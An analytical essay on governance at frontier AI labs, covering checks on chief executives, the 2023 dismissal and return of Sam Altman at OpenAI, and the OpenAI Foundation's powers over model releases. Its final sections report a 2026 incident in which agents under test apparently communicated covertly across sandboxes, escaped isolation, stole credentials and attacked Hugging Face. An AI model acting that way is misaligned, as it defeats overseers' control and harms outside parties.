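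A chief executive who makes such rules may also be able to abolish them. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but point out that a government can write some safeguards into its contracts, which the company cannot change alone, and that abolishing other rules would take power or information from people who could resist. They also think many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable obstacles might prevent most attempts. This is plausible, but they offer no data on how such leaders behave.

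Employees restrain a chief executive only when they disagree with him, and they may side with him instead. Fried and Reiter recount that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by two of the same Forethought researchers, argues that checks could also be weak under state control. It considers what would happen if Western countries merged their work on artificial general intelligence into one project. Today's labs have rivals with the expertise to spot wrongdoing and a commercial reason to expose it, and a merger would remove those rivals. Officials could give the project internal checks and balances, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. The project would also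 have closer ties to the government, which would leave fewer independent centers of power. Davidson and colleagues add that nobody outside the project might know enough to audit its models, and the coup they imagine is led by the head of a government project. The 2024 Forethought note concludes that centralization is "probably net bad" but stresses how uncertain this is, partly because a merger would probably reduce racing between Western labs. The argument is better evidence for the value of having several labs than for the strength of any lab's board. It would be much weaker if one lab pulled far ahead of the rest, which Davidson and colleagues think could happen without a government merger.

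### Conviction over structure

In February 2026, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI put pressure on more than one lab. *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, a 2026 paper by Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA whose abstract appears on LexBlog, compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded. OpenAI had the most elaborate arrangements of any frontier lab for protecting its mission, but it did not visibly resist the government's demands. Anthropic's arrangements were less elaborate, but its leader was willing to risk the whole business, and the company resisted. Goldblatt attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

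Goldblatt also gives legal reasons why OpenAI's form might do little to protect its mission. Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, and it protects directors who sacrifice some profit for that purpose. OpenAI began with a mission and adopted the form to make profit legitimate, so the same protection now covers directors who sacrifice some of the mission for profit. Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, which Goldblatt thinks shields the decisions that most need policing. Finally, a mission as broad as benefiting all humanity gives a court no benchmark for judging whether directors balanced it properly against profit.

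Goldblatt thinks stricter rules for public benefit corporations would not deal with the greatest risks. Commercial pressure can wear down a mission for years without triggering a formal review, and no private company can resist everything a government might do to it. A chief executive can also act alone and bypass the company's governance entirely. Goldblatt still sees some value in structure, because it can expose a failure and give it consequences, which allows outsiders to respond. He regards that visibility as groundwork for federal regulation, so his argument gives only limited support to the view that private checks are enough.

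Two companies in one dispute are too few to show whether leaders' character or company structure explains the difference in how they acted. Anthropic's founders also set up its trust, so their convictions may explain both the trust and the company's resistance. OpenAI may have objected in private, or it may have agreed with the government.

The comparison also provides little evidence about restraint, because it shows a chief executive taking a great commercial risk on principle, not a board or trust overruling one. People who shared his principles could be glad of the result, but a chief executive with worse principles and equal determination would be just as hard to dissuade. The company also loses his conviction when he leaves. If Goldblatt is right that so much depends on one person, the power to replace that person becomes more important.

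### Where the two sides part

The failed dismissal of Altman is evidence for both sides. Aschenbrenner takes it to show that a lab's special governance structure collapses under pressure, which calls for stronger directors or state control. Fried and Reiter take it to show what happens when directors overreach and nobody can correct them, which calls for directors whom investors can remove. Which remedy is better depends on whether the dismissal could have lasted if the board had had good evidence, a willing successor and some support among the staff.

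The two sides also disagree about whether guardians will act at all. Anthropic expected its trustees to intervene rarely, so a lack of interventions is weak evidence either way. Outsiders cannot tell whether guardians have had no reason to act or never will. A case in which guardians blocked a release or forced out an executive against the company's commercial interest would be better evidence.

Votes determine who can remove the people meant to guard the company's mission. Founders' votes can hold off investors who want faster growth, but they can also protect a founder who is chief executive. Defenders of founder control have to explain who would step in if the founders abandoned the mission or agreed on a mistaken course.

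Employees can be a powerful check while a lab needs them, but it is uncertain whose orders they will refuse, the chief executive's or the board's, and how long their refusal will matter. Davidson and colleagues want companies to protect employees' influence before AI can do their jobs, because a chief executive will have less reason to grant it afterwards.

The last disagreement is about governments. Advocates of state control trust courts, elections and military discipline to restrain officials better than boards restrain executives. Davidson and colleagues see the same danger in governments and companies. They would have companies, legislatures and auditors watch one another, and would let governments veto a dangerous project without running it.

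## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman and has to take him back

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and agreed late the following Tuesday to take him back. The episode is unusually well documented because a later lawsuit made private messages and sworn testimony public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, brought the suit against the company, Altman and Microsoft.

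### Four votes out of six

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Microsoft held 49% of that business and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but no investor had a seat on the nonprofit's board. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors were apparently obligated only to the nonprofit's mission of building safe artificial general intelligence that benefits everyone. OpenAI had told investors in writing that they could lose all their money and would be wise to think of their investment as a kind of donation.

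The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three from outside the company were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The nonprofit's charter gave the directors the exclusive right to elect and remove board members, so, unlike directors of an ordinary company, they could remove one another. Four votes were therefore enough to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove him and Brockman from the board.

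Sutskever had wanted a new chief executive for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession in 2023. He then wrote a 52-page memo at the request of the three outside directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, in a form that would disappear, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he knew about them.

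### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday night, the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive, leaving her less than a day to prepare. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft's only warning came from Murati, who phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was dismissed.

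The directors dismissed Altman at noon Pacific time on a video call that did not include Brockman. The vote was 4–0, Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. The board immediately published a statement saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to keep working at OpenAI. He resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers. McCauley testified that board members heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

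On Saturday, Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for Altman's return. Microsoft had publicly reaffirmed its commitment to OpenAI and Murati, but it privately pressed for his reinstatement, according to news reports that Fried and Reiter cite. By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., through which the company could support Altman "in whatever way is needed".

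That weekend, OpenAI's directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, though he could not say what they were.

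On Sunday, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. That night, Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. Altman later confirmed, in a statement published by Microsoft (2023), that he had decided that evening to join the company.

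By Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Nadella said publicly that OpenAI's governance would have to change because "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

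The two sides settled on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and agreed to an investigation of the events. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft soon gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that the settlement suited the company well, because it kept its partner and the directors who had surprised it left.

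### Why the board could not hold out

Altman had the stronger bargaining position because he had a better alternative if the talks failed. He could rebuild the company inside Microsoft with most of the same people. The directors would have had to run OpenAI without him, and by Monday most of its employees had threatened to leave.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees was decisive. Employees who quit a startup usually give up their unvested shares, which they would have earned by staying longer. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at the trial he acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion. Spread evenly over 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each, though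 the real amounts surely varied a great deal. According to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*, Nadella testified that he offered the jobs because employees were already planning to quit en masse. Even so, covering their unvested shares made quitting much cheaper for them.

The letter also solved a coordination problem. Employees who leave in a small group take a risk and the company survives without them, but if nearly everyone leaves, those who stay own shares in an empty company. Once hundreds of people had signed, even an employee with no strong feelings about Altman had good reason to join them. The number of signatures therefore overstates how many employees would have left on their own.

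Staff also stood to lose a large payout. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of shares from employees, who could not otherwise easily sell them. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner wrote that the sale would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion. CNN gave a similar figure of $90 billion, and when employees did sell shares in February 2024, the price implied a valuation of $80 billion. The dismissal derailed the sale, and Altman's return revived it within days.

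The directors also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019, and a new chief executive could not quickly have found as much computing power elsewhere. Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had accepted "a massive dependency" on the lab, GeekWire reported. But Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology and could hire its staff, so it could continue without the nonprofit more easily than the nonprofit could continue without Microsoft.

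Microsoft's 2019 investment agreement also gave it, in effect, a veto over any merger of OpenAI's commercial business. If that right still applied in 2023, the directors could not have merged the business with Anthropic unless Microsoft agreed.

The directors weakened their position by saying so little about why they had dismissed Altman. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Over the weekend, the company told employees that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to its safety practices, and blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board (quoted in MacLellan, 2023, *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*). Employees were thus risking their jobs and savings over a disagreement that the directors would not explain to them, while Altman could tell them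 his side.

At a meeting with the directors, OpenAI's executives argued that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would betray its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She was right in principle, since a nonprofit set up to make AI safe might do more good by closing a dangerous lab than by running it. But closing OpenAI that week would not have stopped the work, because the same researchers would have continued it at Microsoft, under a board elected by shareholders and with nobody charged with protecting the mission. A former employee named Campbell testified that she signed the letter because she expected Microsoft to care less about safety.

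Even so, the directors had some bargaining power, because only they could lawfully reappoint Altman and choose their own successors, and neither Altman nor Nadella really wanted to move OpenAI's staff to Microsoft. Nadella testified that hiring everyone was "definitely not my preferred thing". Altman agreed to give up his board seat, submit to an investigation, and accept D'Angelo staying on the board and Summers joining it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers "too risky". Altman complained about these terms in a text to Microsoft's executives but told them he wanted to save the company.

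### What came out later

In December 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people over three months. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hurriedly, without notifying key people, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had believed that removing him would ease the company's management problems and had not expected it to destabilize the company. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and made him a director again.

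The summary is good evidence about the process, since it criticizes the old directors while confirming that they had the authority to act. It is weaker evidence about Altman's conduct. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check which accusations the lawyers examined or believed. The new directors also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that Taylor, the new chair, explained the findings to reporters. Sutskever, however, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

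GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* describes text messages from Musk's lawsuit in which Altman and Microsoft discussed possible directors while he negotiated his return. Scott firmly opposed Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions, and he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. All of this may be true, but OpenAI's directors had little reason to ignore a company that was ready to hire their whole staff. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his case, so the messages may leave out some of the pressure from other investors.

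Sutskever's deposition shows how weak the directors' evidence was. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. She also told him a claim about Altman's earlier career that she had heard from another executive, and he never asked that executive about it. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to particular employees, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

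The evidence could have been much stronger. In recorded testimony that jurors heard in May 2026, Murati said she had experienced Altman telling one person one thing and another person the opposite. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she also testified that he created chaos and was at times deceptive with her. Had she told employees this in November 2023, at least some of them might have hesitated to sign the letter demanding his return. Instead, Murati, who had supplied most of the case against Altman, signed it too.

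Toner and McCauley also testified that the problem had built up over time. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* recounts McCauley's testimony that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Toner had published a paper that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Altman denied being dishonest.

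Nobody seriously disputes the sequence of events, the board's legal authority or its poor preparation. The witnesses disagree about whether Altman deceived the directors or merely managed people badly, how much Microsoft influenced the outcome, and whether the dismissal had anything to do with safety.

### Was safety a reason?

Many early reports assumed that the board dismissed Altman over safety concerns. A few days after the dismissal, CNN's David Goldman wrote in *How OpenAI so royally screwed up the Sam Altman firing* that directors feared Altman was moving fast enough to risk a global catastrophe. He cited a report that Sutskever and the board thought Altman had gone too far at OpenAI's developer conference earlier that month, where he announced tools for building custom versions of ChatGPT.

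The later evidence mostly contradicts the account that the board dismissed Altman over safety. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. The board's statement did not mention a dangerous product. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying and setting executives against one another, and Toner's summary in court was about honesty and oversight.

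But safety does come up in the directors' own accounts. In his memo, Sutskever also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", Piedmont Exedra reported. Part of the memo concerned whether Altman had misrepresented a colleague's opinion about sending GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that November, to the company's internal safety review board. Sutskever later admitted that he had known about this only second-hand. McCauley worried that the nonprofit was not really overseeing the company just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. At the trial, however, Sutskever described Altman's conduct as unhelpful to "any grand goal", including safe AI, according to WEVE. His complaint therefore seems to be as much about management as about safety.

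These accounts can be reconciled, because directors whose main job is to keep a technology safe need to be able to believe what the chief executive tells them about it. They can dismiss him for a lack of candor out of concern for safety, even if they don't think any particular product is dangerous. Toner and McCauley probably believed something close to this. It is less clear that Sutskever did, since his complaints were largely about how Altman treated his colleagues, and D'Angelo's reasons are harder to establish. No good evidence has emerged that the directors were trying to stop a specific dangerous system.

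OpenAI's staff had to choose between Altman and a board that would not explain why it had dismissed him. They could see no danger to weigh against keeping him. His return is therefore weaker evidence that a lab's staff and investors will override safety than it would be if the directors had found a serious danger and still lost.

### Would a better-prepared board have won?

Critics explain the failure in at least four ways, and each explanation leads to a different forecast for the next board that tries.

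The most common explanation for the board's failure is bad execution. The governance experts MacLellan interviewed criticized a small, inexperienced board that kept its plan from its own chair, surprised investors and announced the dismissal clumsily on a Friday afternoon. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner thought the board had probably consulted outside advisers only briefly, if at all. Sutskever's testimony supports the critics on one point. He seriously misjudged the employees he worked among, expecting them not to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

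The directors made some of these mistakes because they were keeping the plan secret, as they thought Altman would stop it if he found out. A full inquiry requires interviews with employees, and a smooth succession requires a candidate, a major investor and probably several senior managers to know in advance. Any of them might warn the chief executive. Brockman, the chair whose absence surprised the experts, was Altman's closest ally on the board. Directors could instead suspend a chief executive while outside lawyers investigate, which would let them gather evidence openly, but they would still need employees to keep working in the meantime.

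Fried and Reiter blame OpenAI's governance structure for the crisis. They doubt that directors chosen by people with money at risk would have let it happen, because such directors would have known Microsoft's views before they acted and would have had its support if they went ahead. This is plausible, but directors who dismiss a chief executive only when the largest investor agrees are a check on behalf of investors, and OpenAI had created its board to be able to overrule investors.

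A third explanation is that employees wanted to protect the share sale. Foley & Lardner's lawyers thought it understandable that they would oppose any decision that threatened it. If this was the main cause, the board's mistake was to dismiss Altman when it did. It could have waited a few weeks for the sale to close, or persuaded Thrive to go ahead without him. Some of the evidence does not fit this explanation. Pachocki and others resigned on the first day, when Microsoft had not publicly offered to replace what they might lose. Sutskever also signed the letter, though he testified that he was not worried about his own shares.

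The last explanation is loyalty. Altman had hired many of the staff, raised the money and secured the company's computing power, and the lawyers at Foley & Lardner concluded that his following gave him "the real power". But some people who supported his return were not devoted to him. Murati distrusted him, Sutskever had been trying to remove him for months, and Campbell was worried about Microsoft. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Fear that the company would collapse seems to have mattered more to them than affection for him.

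| Explanation | Forecast for a better-prepared board | Evidence that fits poorly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad execution | It would probably succeed, given first-hand evidence, a committed successor and public reasons | Preparing openly would have warned Altman |
| Bad structure | Preparation would help little unless investors had a say in choosing the directors | Employees, whom investors do not control, made the decisive threat |
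| Staff money | It would succeed if it protected employees' shares or waited for the sale to close | Some researchers resigned on the first day |
| Loyalty to Altman | It would fail against a popular founder and might succeed against another chief executive | Executives who distrusted Altman also signed |

The explanations overlap, and none is enough alone. Bad execution best explains why the board lost so quickly, while the completeness of its defeat is best explained by employees' shares and Microsoft's offer. The board would have had a much better chance with Murati's first-hand testimony, her firm commitment to stay and a guarantee for the share sale. Microsoft would still have been rich enough, and willing, to hire anyone who left. The directors could have reduced that threat only by telling Microsoft enough in advance to win its support, or at least its neutrality.

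### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Forced departures are rare at ordinary companies too. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the economist Lucian Taylor reported that large American companies force out about 2% of their chief executives a year. His model could explain such a low rate only if boards behaved as though replacing a chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of that figure to the entrenchment of chief executives and little of it to real costs to the company. Directors usually keep a chief executive longer than is good for shareholders, even where the shareholders can replace the directors.

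By this standard, OpenAI's board was unusually willing to act. The low rate also means that a few quiet years say little about whether a lab's board is weak. If five companies each had a 2% chance a year of dismissing their chief executive, they would together expect 0.3 dismissals in three years, and the chance of none at all would be about 74%:

0.98<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.74

If no frontier lab forces out its chief executive for several years, the labs' directors may be beholden to their chief executives, or they may just be acting like directors at other companies.

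The 2% figure does not measure how unusual it was for the dismissal to fail. It counts only chief executives who left, not those who talked a board out of dismissing them or returned within days. It also comes mostly from mature companies with professional managers. A founder who has recruited the staff and is still raising the money is probably harder to remove.

### What the case shows about learning, blocking and replacing

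The board was weakest at finding out what the company was doing. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Toner and McCauley learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley testified that she found this "extremely concerning", while Toner was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman replied that the directors had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably had not emailed them about this release. According to McCauley, the directors came to doubt what he told them. They got better information only when two of his senior colleagues secretly gave it to them. This arrangement is fragile because it depends on somebody close to the chief executive being willing to risk their job.

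The crisis did not test the board's power to block a product. The directors did not order OpenAI to delay or withdraw one that November, so nobody knows whether managers would have obeyed or employees would have resigned. Halting one release might well have provoked less resistance than removing a founder, since employees would have lost less and the company would have stayed intact. But the board could not have stopped the release of ChatGPT, whatever its legal powers, because it learned of the release from Twitter.

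The board used its legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Altman had once remarked that the board's legal ability to fire him "didn't quite work" and called this a governance failure. At the trial, his lawyer had him clarify that the old board had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its own successors, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Both descriptions are accurate. No court or shareholder overruled the directors, but they reversed their decision because they were about to lose the people and money they needed.

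One such case is enough to refute the idea that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive is a sufficient check, but it cannot show that boards generally fail. Even a method of dismissal that works nine times in ten has a one in ten chance of failing on its first use, and this board used a poor method. Aschenbrenner is right that OpenAI's structure collapsed the first time anyone tested it, but his broader claim about the labs rests on one test of one company's board.

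The failure may also have weakened the threat of dismissal, since everyone at OpenAI now knows that a dismissal can be reversed. For Altman to take a new threat seriously, directors would have to convince him that they could make a second dismissal last.

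## What the OpenAI Foundation can now stop, and whether it has

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation but kept it under the control of its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. Most of what the public knows about the Foundation's powers comes from those conditions.

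### The restructuring

The Foundation owns 26% of the commercial company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that tracks whether OpenAI keeps to the conditions, valued the stake at close to $200 billion. The Foundation's control comes from separate Class N shares. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations.

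According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the commercial company's directors, and can remove them, as long as it holds its Class N shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors.

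The Foundation's directors can give up the Class N shares. They must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before they agree to a change of control or to a charter amendment that ends their sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review such a change and can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, but has no express right to veto the change.

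The memorandum also requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. This is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary balancing duty, but Aguilar and Bracy note that the company's charter does not define "safety and security". The rule's effect therefore depends largely on who decides which issues it covers. For example, a contract with the Pentagon might or might not count, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether its Pentagon contract went through safety review.

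The Safety and Security Committee, now part of the Foundation, can demand changes to a model or halt its release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024 under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and it reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model that month. Kolter may attend every meeting of the commercial board and receives the information its directors regularly get.

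Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told the San Diego public broadcaster KPBS (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. How active that role is depends partly on documents that OpenAI has kept private. According to Not For Private Gain, these include the contract and the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

### How a release decision travels

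OpenAI's decision to release its Astra model in September 2026 shows who can influence a release. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

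Staff test the model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, ask for deeper testing or judge the safeguards inadequate. It then advises the chief executive or someone he designates, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The chief executive or his designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. He can decide without hearing from the group, so it cannot hold up a decision.

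The framework lets the committee review the decision and demand reports, and lets the board reverse the decision. OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, and had not added the committee's power to halt a release by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain complained about the omission. It is therefore unclear whether the committee must approve every major release or merely has a chance to object. If its approval isn't required, a release can go ahead because the committee is too busy or badly informed to object, rather than having to wait until the committee acts.

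| Who decides | Can they say no? | Who can overrule a no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Advisory Group | Only as advice | The chief executive or his designee |
| Chief executive or his designee | Yes | The board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Yes, even if the model passes OpenAI's thresholds | Probably the Foundation's board, which gave the committee its authority |
| Foundation's board | Yes, and it can also replace the commercial company's directors | Nobody within OpenAI |

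On August 7, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*, the first of its models to reach that level. It had launched the model by September 11. OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model became Critical, and Not For Private Gain criticized it for improvising Astra's safeguards instead. The public record does not appear to show what the advisory group recommended, whether Altman made the final decision, or whether the committee approved it.

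The committee has delayed other models. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that its requests for information before its final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. His mention of a final review suggests that the committee normally examines a model before release, which the old board could not do with ChatGPT in 2022.

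This is the best evidence that the Foundation can slow OpenAI down. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether Altman wanted to release them sooner. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the 11 members of the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sit on the board of the commercial company. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on September 9, 2026. The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only the Foundation. OpenAI met that deadline with about six weeks to spare, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company. Christiano also attends the commercial board's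 meetings as a non-voting observer.

The Foundation's power to replace the commercial company's directors is therefore held mostly by nine of those directors, who would be voting on their own removal. If the board decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the nine to join them. Without those votes, they can still question decisions and warn the attorneys general.

Having the same directors on both boards has some advantages. The directors who dismissed Altman knew too little about the company, and people who sit on both boards should know more. They also have the same legal duty on safety in both roles. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit scholar, is more worried about their attitude, and told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

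Several people on the boards also have money in companies that deal with OpenAI. According to court filings from Musk's lawsuit cited in the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine such companies. The largest, worth about $1.7 billion, is in Helion Energy, a fusion company that OpenAI has been negotiating to buy power from. Altman also owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, as do OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Adam D'Angelo, the only one still on the board of the four directors who dismissed Altman. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum.

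Other directors have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires most of the commercial company's directors to be independent, but that company's board decides which directors qualify. Not For Private Gain accepts that OpenAI meets the requirement under a narrow definition of independence, since Altman is the only director who works there.

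Altman has a clear conflict of interest when OpenAI buys from a company in which he owns shares. The conflict is less direct when he decides whether to release a model, though faster growth at OpenAI would probably mean more business for companies that sell it chips and power. No public evidence shows that anyone's holdings changed a decision about safety, but those holdings make it harder to rely on directors' private assurances that the mission comes first.

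Jesse Fried thinks the present directors are "not really constrained any more" than those of 2023, though he doubts they will use that freedom soon (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). If he is right, the directors have the legal power to restrain Altman but may not want to use it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI tests its agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline from OpenAI's technical report, an outside investigation and news reports.

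In May, agents in separate sandboxes began communicating on an improvised message board. OpenAI staff noticed but did not realize how serious it was. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and restarted its cybersecurity tests three days later, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.

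About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. Over one weekend they carried out more than 17,000 actions, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. During these tests, the company had not been running its system for monitoring models' written reasoning.

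The committee could not have prevented the attack by halting a release, because OpenAI was still testing the models. Its authority also covers the company's safety practices during development, so it could have demanded stronger sandboxes or an end to the tests. But it would have had to know about the problem, and it is not public whether managers told the committee about the message board or the earlier escapes.

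They may have had little to tell it, since they apparently did not understand what was happening either. Kolter's right to see what the commercial board sees helps little if that board is also uninformed. So the attack is weak evidence that Altman evaded the Foundation's oversight, and better evidence that the company could not supply the information that oversight depends on.

Not For Private Gain goes further and rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. The staff's decisions in June and July look poor in hindsight, but carelessness would explain them as well as a preference for profit would. Moreover, the rule binds directors, who may not have known about the decisions.

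Critics also point to changes among OpenAI's safety staff. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists four OpenAI safety teams as dissolved, including the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The head of safety systems did announce his departure days before the attack.

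### Who ordered the pauses?

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times after the attack. It first paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28.

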